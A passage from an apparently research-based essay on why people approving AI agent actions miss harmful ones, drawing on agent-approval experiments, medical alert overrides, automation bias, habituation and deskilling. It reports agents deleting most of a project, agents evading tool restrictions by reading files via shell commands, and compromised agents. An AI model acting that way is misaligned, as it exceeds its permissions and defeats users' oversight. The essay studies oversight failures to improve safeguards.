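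It is less clear why people with rules approved so much more than people without them. Selection explains part of the difference in the table, because anyone who had written "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so only the more permissive participants answered them. But the 20-point gap counts everything the rules blocked as stopped, so selection can't explain all of the difference. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which could have biased it, but the gap was larger, at 25 points, among the people recruited before that. Participants in all three groups reported about the same high sense of control, so the rule-writers did not notice that they were less well protected.

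### Why one rate is four times the other

Session length explains the least of the gap between the experiments. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands. If none of them had tired during the session, the gap would shrink from 46 percentage points to about 43. Fatigue could still have built up beforehand, since people who use coding agents for a living may have already clicked through thousands of prompts.

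The base rates of harmful actions also differed greatly. Seven of Yan's 18 actions (39%) were overreach, whereas a tester who had already answered 50 prompts for Anthropic saw one dangerous command in more than 50. Someone whose assistant tries to buy things unasked within the first few minutes learns to watch for similar actions. Still, people don't always catch more harmful actions when those actions are frequent. In Yan's automatic-review group, seven of every ten prompts were overreach, and people refused a slightly smaller share of them than the group that saw all 18 actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were violations, and volunteers with a plain prompt approved 55% of those violations. But these base rates are all high. No experiment compares 39% with 1%, and the largest effect may well lie between those rates.

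Signal detection theory gives a rough way to test whether a low base rate could have produced the whole gap by making testers less ready to refuse. Yan's participants had a d′, a measure of how well people tell harmful requests from harmless ones, of about 1.8. If Anthropic's testers had matched that and refused 3% of harmless requests, the rate at which real Claude Code users refuse prompts of any kind, they would have caught about 47% of the dangerous commands. To catch only 13.6% with the same d′, they would have had to refuse only about one harmless request in 500. So unless the testers hardly ever refused harmless requests, they were also worse at telling dangerous commands from routine ones, either because they couldn't interpret the commands or because they didn't read them. This is only a plausibility check, because the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

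An obvious possible explanation for that difference is how easy the request is to understand. People can tell what will happen from "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", but usually not from a shell command. They can recognize even a clearly dangerous command only if they read it and know what its parts do. Hossain's results also point to this explanation, because screens with more evidence raised the catch rate.

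The studies also differed in the kind of harm. In Yan's study, an action was harmful if the task did not call for it, so anyone who remembered the task had enough information to object. Anthropic's testers had to recognize that a command would do damage. The difference in severity should have made Anthropic's testers more likely to refuse, since a dangerous command is a better reason to refuse than $12 of insurance. Some harm is also hard to see in any approval request. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% of them noticed.

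The task participants were given may matter as much as any of this. Yan told people that their task was to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if they were supervising a new employee. Anthropic's testers had come to do a coding study, and the prompts interrupted it.

All of these conditions changed together, so we can't tell from the data how many of the 46 points each one accounts for. Nobody has yet tested plainly worded requests when only one in a hundred is harmful, or shell commands with people who have nothing else to do. The Anthropic result is the better guide for developers clicking through command prompts in a long session, though their rate is probably somewhat higher because their own files are at risk. Yan's result is closer to what to expect when an approver gives full attention to a short run of plainly worded requests. An office manager who approves an agent's emails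 and payments falls between the two, because the requests are as readable as Yan's, but harmful ones are as rare as in a coding session and the manager has other work to do.

### How approvals fail in practice

The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show what these failures look like outside experiments. They date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from public GitHub issue pages. In 158 of them, the agent caused confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

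In the 80 cases where users had turned on automatic approval, they accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. If they had left the prompts on and answered them as Anthropic's testers did, they would have stopped the harmful action in about 11 of the 80 cases.

Where the prompt did not show a command's effect on the files, reading it carefully might not have been enough to judge whether the command was safe. In one example, a user asked the agent, Codex, to replace a single word in a file. Codex asked permission to run a one-line script that checks whether the file exists, edits it in place and then searches it for the result. The user could also tick an option never to be asked about that editing command again. The script was harmless, but a user would have to work through all of it to know that. Short commands can be even harder to judge. A request to run "python3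 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains, and a user can't see that code by reading the prompt.

Sometimes one sensible decision removes the protection from all later actions. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Agents can also get around refusals. In 77 reports, the restrictions on an agent's built-in tools did not cover shell commands, so an agent that could not open a file with a built-in tool could still read it with a shell command.

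In the reports that record when the user became aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately. This figure is somewhat too high, since users don't report damage they never discover. People notice a missing folder far more readily than the command that is about to delete it. But it was too late to fully undo the loss in 40% of the reports that record whether recovery was possible.

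## What do override rates in medicine say about warnings people can dismiss?

Experiments on agent approval are few and recent, whereas hospitals have more than 20 years of records on how doctors respond to computer warnings about their orders. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, but a dismissal is a mistake only if the warning was right, and medical warnings are often wrong. The high dismissal rate therefore doesn't prove that dismissible warnings don't work, though people often cite it as proof.

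### How a prescribing alert works

A prescribing alert appears when a doctor's order breaks one of the software's rules about allergies, other drugs, age or kidney function. It describes the problem, such as a new antibiotic strengthening the effect of the patient's blood thinner. The doctor can change the order, cancel it, or override the alert and proceed. Many systems prompt the doctor for a reason for overriding, and common reasons are that the doctor will monitor the patient or that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Some alerts are pop-ups that the doctor must respond to before continuing, while passive alerts, such as a line of text beside the order, need no response.

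*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Clinicians who later checked the patients' charts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides to be appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that raters judged appropriate |
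|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Allergy alerts are the type of alert that clinicians are most often right to override, partly because many recorded allergies aren't allergies. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) quotes a clinician whose patients' records list itching, a common side effect of opioids, as an allergy, so the alert reappears with every opioid order.

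Later work has not changed these findings much. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, still takes its overall override rates from Poly and colleagues. It rates the evidence that overrides are common as moderate, and the evidence for any precise rate as very low. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

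### From override rate to catch rate

The same override rate can go with very different catch rates. Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and the 100 they accept are all justified. If 80% of the overrides were right, the other 180 dismissed a real problem, so doctors acted on 100 of 280 justified alerts, a catch rate of 36%. If 95% of the overrides were right, only 45 dismissed a real problem, and the catch rate is 69%.

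catch rate = justified alerts accepted ÷ (justified alerts accepted + justified alerts overridden)

The two catch rates also depend on how many of the accepted alerts were justified, which studies of overrides seldom check. If only half of the 100 accepted alerts were justified, the rates would fall to 22% and 53%.

Doctors can override two kinds of alerts at nearly the same rate but catch very different shares of the real problems. In a study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, one of the 23 in the review, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. Raters judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Assuming again that every accepted alert was justified, doctors caught about 78% of the allergy problems and 24% of the kidney problems.

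*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) assessed accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, which is better than assessing overrides alone. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 passive alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Only 28 of the alerts (7%) were justified, and doctors heeded 13 of those, a catch rate of 46%. With so few justified alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. The doctors wrongly accepted between 2% and 4% of the unjustified alerts, depending on how six undecided cases are counted. That gives a d′ (the ability to tell justified from unjustified alerts) of 1.7 to 1.9, about the same as for Yan's participants. The doctors overrode 93% of all the alerts, a rate that on its own would make them seem to be ignoring the system.

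The sample isn't typical, because Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode and left out interaction alerts. But the study does show that computer logs can overstate how often doctors heed alerts. The log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

These catch rates leave out errors that triggered no alert. One review summarized by AHRQ found that alerts appeared for 38% to 91% of the problems that should have triggered one. Even if doctors caught 69% of the errors they were alerted to, the doctor and the software together would stop only 26% to 63% of the errors that should have triggered an alert.

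### What "appropriate" leaves open

In most of these studies, a panel wrote criteria based on published guidelines, and raters applied them to the charts. The raters' kappa scores were 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), so they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria may be too strict or too lenient. Two studies in the review covered the same three years and found the same 60% override rate for interaction alerts, yet raters judged 68% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 12% in the other. The implied catch rates are 68% and 43%. The doctors may have behaved differently, but it seems at least as likely that the raters used different standards. In Seoul, reviewers had no stated reasons to consult and agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether an alert was justified and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well.

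When doctors do give a reason for overriding a warning, it may not be the real one. A junior doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) said that nobody knows how to answer: "So you just choose something that makes sense".

An appropriate override also doesn't show that the doctor read the alert. Someone who dismissed all 382 alerts in Seoul unread would have been right 93% of the time and caught none of the real problems. Approval rates for AI agent actions likewise don't show whether people read the requests they approve.

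Not every wrong override injures someone. AHRQ reports that in the four studies that followed patients after doctors overrode an allergy alert, between 0% and 6% of patients had an adverse drug event. The share of wrong orders that doctors catch therefore doesn't measure the share of injuries they prevent, unless they catch dangerous and trivial errors equally often.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert for too long

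In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, meaning that doctors get more alerts than they can sort through, many of them uninformative. The other is desensitization, meaning that an alert loses its effect the longer people have seen it. A hospital would treat overload by removing alerts, and desensitization by retiring or redesigning old ones.

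The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines that were due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders.

- For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower. If the effect compounds, three more reminders per visit would cut acceptance by about two thirds.
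- For each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, acceptance was 10% lower.
- The number of patients and visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.
- Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

This supports the overload explanation, but the study compares different clinicians, and those who get many reminders could differ in other ways that explain part of the drop. Some of the drop may also not be fatigue, because a doctor who had a good reason to decline a reminder in March will probably decline it again in April for the same reason. The study is little help on drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had almost no room to fall.

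Clinicians may still become desensitized to other alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The 20 junior doctors Newton interviewed also described growing complacent. Some became more careful after making an error, then grew complacent again when nothing went wrong for a while.

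### What happens when hospitals cut alerts

Hospitals can remove many alerts without obvious harm. AHRQ describes a test of two commercial alert systems on the same patients. The system that used more of the patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts, detected more of the real problems, and raised fewer false alarms. Two other studies found no increase in severe allergic reactions after allergy alerts for penicillin-type antibiotics were removed or modified.

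The evidence that doctors catch more errors when they see fewer alerts is weaker. In two randomized trials, the odds of a medication error were 15% lower with improved systems than with standard ones. But the improvements in that group of studies included barcodes and extra checks by pharmacists, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to fewer alerts.

Accuracy may matter more than number. In April 2024, pharmacists at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital revised the dose rule for a children's nasal spray. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, report that alerts about the spray rose from two to four a month to about 3,000 in May. Doctors became more responsive, at least on average. The share of all flagged prescriptions that they did not go on to issue rose from 22% in March to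 40% in May, because most of the new alerts concerned a dose they were willing to correct. (By December the share was back to 33%, about what the trend before the revision would have predicted.)

Khan and Schnipper's interviews suggest why hospitals rarely cut alerts on their own. The committees that approve alerts fear blame for a missed danger, often respond to an accident by adding a pop-up, and seldom remove old ones. An information systems staff member called an alert that clinicians accept 20% of the time "a really good" one. The alerts take up other people's time. At one large health system, clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive alerts, or roughly five seconds each. A company that adds an approval prompt after every agent mishap would have the same incentives.

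### Hard stops, soft stops and passive alerts

The Shanghai hospital used three levels of alert. Doctors could ignore a reminder, but a warning required them to change the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and a mandatory alert required them to change it. Doctors withheld 1% of the prescriptions that drew a reminder, 54% of those that drew a warning and 97% of those that drew a mandatory alert. The hospital didn't assign the levels at random, and it presumably kept the mandatory level for the clearest errors, so the type of alert explains only part of the difference.

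When a pharmacist was online, the system sent them the doctor's written reason and treated 30 seconds of silence as approval. Pharmacists were sent reasons for only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged prescriptions, and 295 of those were approved because the time ran out. Pharmacists objected to 220 of the rest. Doctors rejected 60 of the objections and issued 58 of those prescriptions anyway, so they could override even a pharmacist's refusal.

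*Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of preventing duplicate laboratory tests. A hard stop, which doctors could pass only by phoning the laboratory and justifying the test, prevented 92.3% of the duplicates. An alert they could bypass on screen prevented 42.6%. In an earlier two-year study by the same group (abstract reproduced on IVTeam), the hard stop blocked 11,790 duplicate orders with no reported ill effects. These figures don't account for the time doctors spent on the phone.

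Blocking worked well there because a wrong block does little harm. If the patient needs a second blood test, the doctor makes a phone call. Blocking a drug can do far more harm, as a randomized trial in Philadelphia showed in 2006 and 2007. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that increases the risk of bleeding. Doctors could get past the alert only by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Doctors in the comparison group saw no alert, and a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, which was the usual practice.

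With the alert, doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of cases (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the comparison group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined. Four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert had necessary treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The ethics board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. The investigators traced no infection or clot to the delays, but the board ended the trial early.

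Nobody counted the bleeds that the alert prevented, so it may have done more good than harm. The 57% includes every abandoned order, even the ones the four patients needed, so it doesn't measure how often the alert stopped harmful orders.

Warnings that block nothing can also work. At a Boston emergency department, Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, put a red highlight around the checkbox of any order that someone had already placed during the visit. Unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for imaging, but did not change significantly for drugs, where they were already rare. Timing and motive probably explain why the highlight worked when the Shanghai reminders stopped almost nothing. The Boston doctors saw the highlight before they had decided, and none of them wanted an accidental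 second test, whereas the Shanghai doctors had already written a prescription that most of them presumably wanted.

On average, alerts seem to improve prescribing despite the overrides. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found a benefit for prescribing in 58. Randomized trials, which provide stronger evidence, found a benefit less often, in eight of 13 compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement, including shorter stays in intensive care in one randomized trial. Most of the reviewed studies did not meet the review's quality criteria.

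### A trader and 711 alerts

A trading error at Citigroup shows that warnings can overload people even when the warnings are right. On May 2, 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in European markets before the trader could cancel the order.

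The order produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* (2024) explains that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, so reading every alert required scrolling through about 40 screens. The trader was able to dismiss all the soft blocks without scrolling, and did. The FCA, quoted in The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*, also criticized the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million.

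An agent that asks for one approval of a long list of payments or file changes creates the same problem. The person is shown every item, but the screen makes it much easier to approve them all than to find a bad one.

### What carries over to agents

Override rates convert to catch rates the same way for agents as in medicine, and blocking involves the same tradeoff. The medical catch rates are harder to transfer, because a prescribing alert names a specific danger and most approval prompts don't. For that reason alone, people should catch fewer problems with a prompt that names no danger than doctors do with an alert, and automation bias should lower the rate further.

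Approvers may also find it easier to refuse an action than doctors find it to heed an alert. A doctor has already chosen the drug and has to reverse that choice, while an office manager may have no attachment to a payment the agent proposed. This might help explain why Yan's participants, who got no warnings, refused 60% of overreach while doctors in Seoul heeded 46% of justified alerts. But overreach was also far more common in Yan's study than justified alerts were in Seoul, which might explain some of the difference.

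The medical evidence is most applicable when a person can overrule an automatic reviewer's block. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands. If its users heeded justified blocks only as often as the Seoul doctors heeded justified alerts (46%), 41% of dangerous commands would stay blocked (0.89 × 0.46). Only 7% of the Seoul alerts were justified, so users might do better if a larger share of the reviewer's blocks are justified.

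Making the block harder to pass would keep more of the 89%, but wrong blocks would do more harm. That may be acceptable for a duplicate file transfer, which can wait, as a duplicate blood test can. If an agent is restoring a hospital's failed server, the company would need someone who can lift the block within minutes and who understands the command well enough to keep the block in place when the reviewer was right.

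## Why do attentive people approve things they should stop?

A person can read a request, know the job well and still approve a harmful action. Experiments, most older than AI agents, suggest four causes. People trust what a machine proposes (automation bias), stop noticing a message they have seen many times (habituation), miss things that rarely appear (the rare-target effect), and lose the knowledge they need to judge work they no longer do. Telling people to check more carefully has usually done little to help.

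### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it, as when an office manager pays a forged invoice because the agent proposed the payment. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when the manager overlooks a leaked file because no automatic check raised an alarm.

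*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an early experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. For half of them, a computer aid announced each event that needed a response. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although a look at the gauges or map would have exposed the mistake. Students expected the aid to make some mistakes, and put its reliability at about 81% when it was really 94%. But those who felt most strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended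 to make the most errors. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students they had to verify the aid's directives or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced the average number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't help them notice events the aid had missed. This kind of training seems to make people question the advice they get, but not look for problems they haven't been told about.

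Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a review of the research that attention is central to both kinds of error. People monitor a machine worst when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most approvers. They also found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's training did reduce the bias without eliminating it, cutting errors of commission by a third.

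#### Does expertise protect people?

Experience helps, but how much varies a lot between studies. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery).

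| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The most experienced readers ignored the false aneurysms, but wrong suggestions led equally senior mammogram readers to misread more than half of the cases where they appeared. The aneurysm study had only nine readers, so it could be luck that none of the senior ones was swayed. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the AI system was also simulated, so the study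 measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

Experts can also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting good advice. Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies on the subject, people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Experts who distrusted all advice would resist bad suggestions but also ignore good ones. The senior mammogram readers don't seem to have done this, since they did as well as anyone when the suggestion was right.

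Some of these errors begin with where people look. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. When an automatic reviewer passes an agent's action, the person who checks it afterwards could also look less closely and miss problems.

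#### Advice from language models

Language models explain their answers, which can make their mistakes more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

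Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 8 to 20). The score averages all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but they were still vulnerable after 20 hours of it.

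People may be most likely to accept a wrong answer when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, read a language model's answer with its cited sources, and then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25 when they judged that no source supported the model, but only 8 times out of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

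Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with apparent support may have been harder to recognize as wrong. The pattern is still worrying for payments, because an agent's request to pay a forged invoice comes with the invoice as apparent support. The physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the model's, which is a common suggestion for preventing automation bias, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers.

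The format of an AI's advice can affect how often people accept its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three formats of advice from GPT-4. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in roughly 25% to 31% of cases after seeing a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, and in 63% to 80% after seeing a ranked list of five possibilities. The list may have made the top entry look well considered, though one might expect it to encourage comparison. The results are only roughly comparable because the leading diagnosis was wrong in just four to seven cases per format, and not always for the same patients.

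Some published rates of automation bias look much lower because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue replaced a correct first judgment with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. Counted the same way, Chanda's physicians went from right to wrong in 3% of decisions (23 of 736). In the tissue study, time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

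#### Accountability

Making people answerable for the result may not make them check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested this on airline pilots in simulated flights and found that the accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. It is also much harder for a company to make a manager feel accountable than to require the manager's signature.

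Pilots also tended to remember seeing instrument readings they had expected but that weren't there. This is a problem for post-hoc sign-off because a manager could sincerely attest to seeing evidence that never existed. Sign-off is also especially prone to automation bias if the manager judges the work from the agent's own summary. Blocking pre-approval is prone to this bias too, because every request is in effect a recommendation to approve.

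### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is a decrease in response to something that keeps recurring. Brain scans show that activity in the visual processing areas drops steeply the second time people see a computer security warning, and drops further with later exposures.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, used brain imaging and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over five days. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered between days. In their three-week field experiment with permission warnings, which ask whether software may use private data, people heeded the warnings less and less. A second group saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. This group's compliance declined much more slowly and was still high after three weeks.

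Because the response weakens at such an early stage of perception, a person may never weigh the danger at all. Habituation can also spread between similar messages, even when people know that the messages are different. An agent's permission prompts are especially prone to this because a request to delete a folder that has no backup usually appears in the same box, with the same buttons, as the 50 harmless requests before it. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this explanation, although that experiment can't separate habituation from tiredness or haste.

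Some repeated messages keep their effect longer. Ancker and colleagues found that doctors' acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over several months. Perhaps doctors learn something new from each reminder that a particular patient needs a vaccine, while most permission prompts give users no new information. If so, showing what is unusual about a request might help more than changing the color of the prompt.

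Vance and colleagues show that design can slow habituation. There is much less evidence on whether training, expertise or accountability can slow it, and people who don't know their attention has dropped can hardly correct for it. Habituation does the most harm in blocking pre-approval and notification-only approval, where the same message may appear dozens of times a day. It should matter less in sampled review, because reviewers set out to examine a few items and don't have to dismiss them to get on with other work.

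### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The tools were no better hidden when they were rare, but people got used to finding nothing and stopped searching sooner.

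This seems to be mainly a change in people's threshold for reporting a target. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that as targets became rarer, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms, while their ability to tell pictures with a target from pictures without one did not fall. Several attempts to get people to adopt a better threshold failed, but a short burst of practice with common targets and feedback after each answer worked. People then kept the better threshold for a while after targets became rare again.

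Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed this account in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. In many of the misses in their experiment, people saw the target but had already pressed the "no" key out of habit. When they could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed that with more realistic pictures of baggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Both findings probably hold for their own tasks. A button to take back an approval within a few seconds would let approvers correct a hasty click, but it would not help those who never saw the problem.

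Experts show the same effect in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists in the hospital screening were specialists who believed they were responsible for real patients, but this did not remove the effect.

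These results can be used to estimate how rarity would affect people who approve agent actions. Yan's participants refused 60% of overreach when it made up 39% of actions. They would refuse about 34% if rarity raised their threshold as much as it did for the radiologists, and about 24% if it raised their threshold as much as in the 2005 experiment. Both estimates assume that their d′ stays the same and that evidence follows the usual bell curves. They are rough guesses, because searching a picture isn't the same as reading a payment request. But they suggest that rarity could account for much, but not all, of the gap between Yan's 60% and the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers.

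Blocking pre-approval works worst when the agent asks about everything, because harmless requests then far outnumber harmful ones. Sampled review has the same problem if the sample is random, since harm is as rare in the sample as in the whole. A reviewer who selects riskier actions sees harm more often and should miss a smaller share of the harmful actions they review.

### Loss of skill and context

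A supervisor who no longer does a job gradually becomes worse at judging it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the same is now happening to people who oversee AI agents.

Attentive people can lose the skill and the context they need to judge an agent's actions. Skill fades over months. An office manager who leaves all payments to the agent may forget how each supplier normally bills, and a new manager may never learn it. Context can disappear within a single task. If the agent has taken 40 steps since the manager last looked, even a skilled manager may not know why it now wants to move a folder.

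The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. These doctors were still performing every examination themselves, which gave them more practice than someone gets from only approving an agent's work.

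The evidence is thinner for agents. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new experiment, and the support they cite specifically on agents is largely interviews and developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions across a long plan. The difference is real, but people who work with an agent every day may still learn which mistakes it tends to make.

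Fatigue could also create a feedback loop, though nobody has yet shown that this happens in practice. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write requests that read smoothly. Those requests would give users less information to judge by, when fatigue had already made them worse at judging.

This process erodes expertise, so hiring an expert helps only temporarily. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do some of the work without AI. That could preserve skill, but in the middle of a task the approver also needs context, which means seeing what the agent has done and why. A "verify" prompt or a threat of blame provides neither skill nor context. The problem is probably worst for post-hoc sign-off, because the signer has to reconstruct a whole job from its result. Pre-approval that blocks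 the agent keeps the person closer to the work, but a single command may still make little sense without the 40 steps before it.

### Attention problems and threshold problems

The right remedy depends on whether approvers fail to take in the requests or take them in but give them the benefit of the doubt. Habituation mostly reduces attention, while rarity mostly raises the amount of evidence approvers need before they stop something. Automation bias can involve either problem: the radiologists who barely looked at unflagged cancers weren't paying enough attention, while the physicians in Chanda's study read the sources and gave them too much weight.

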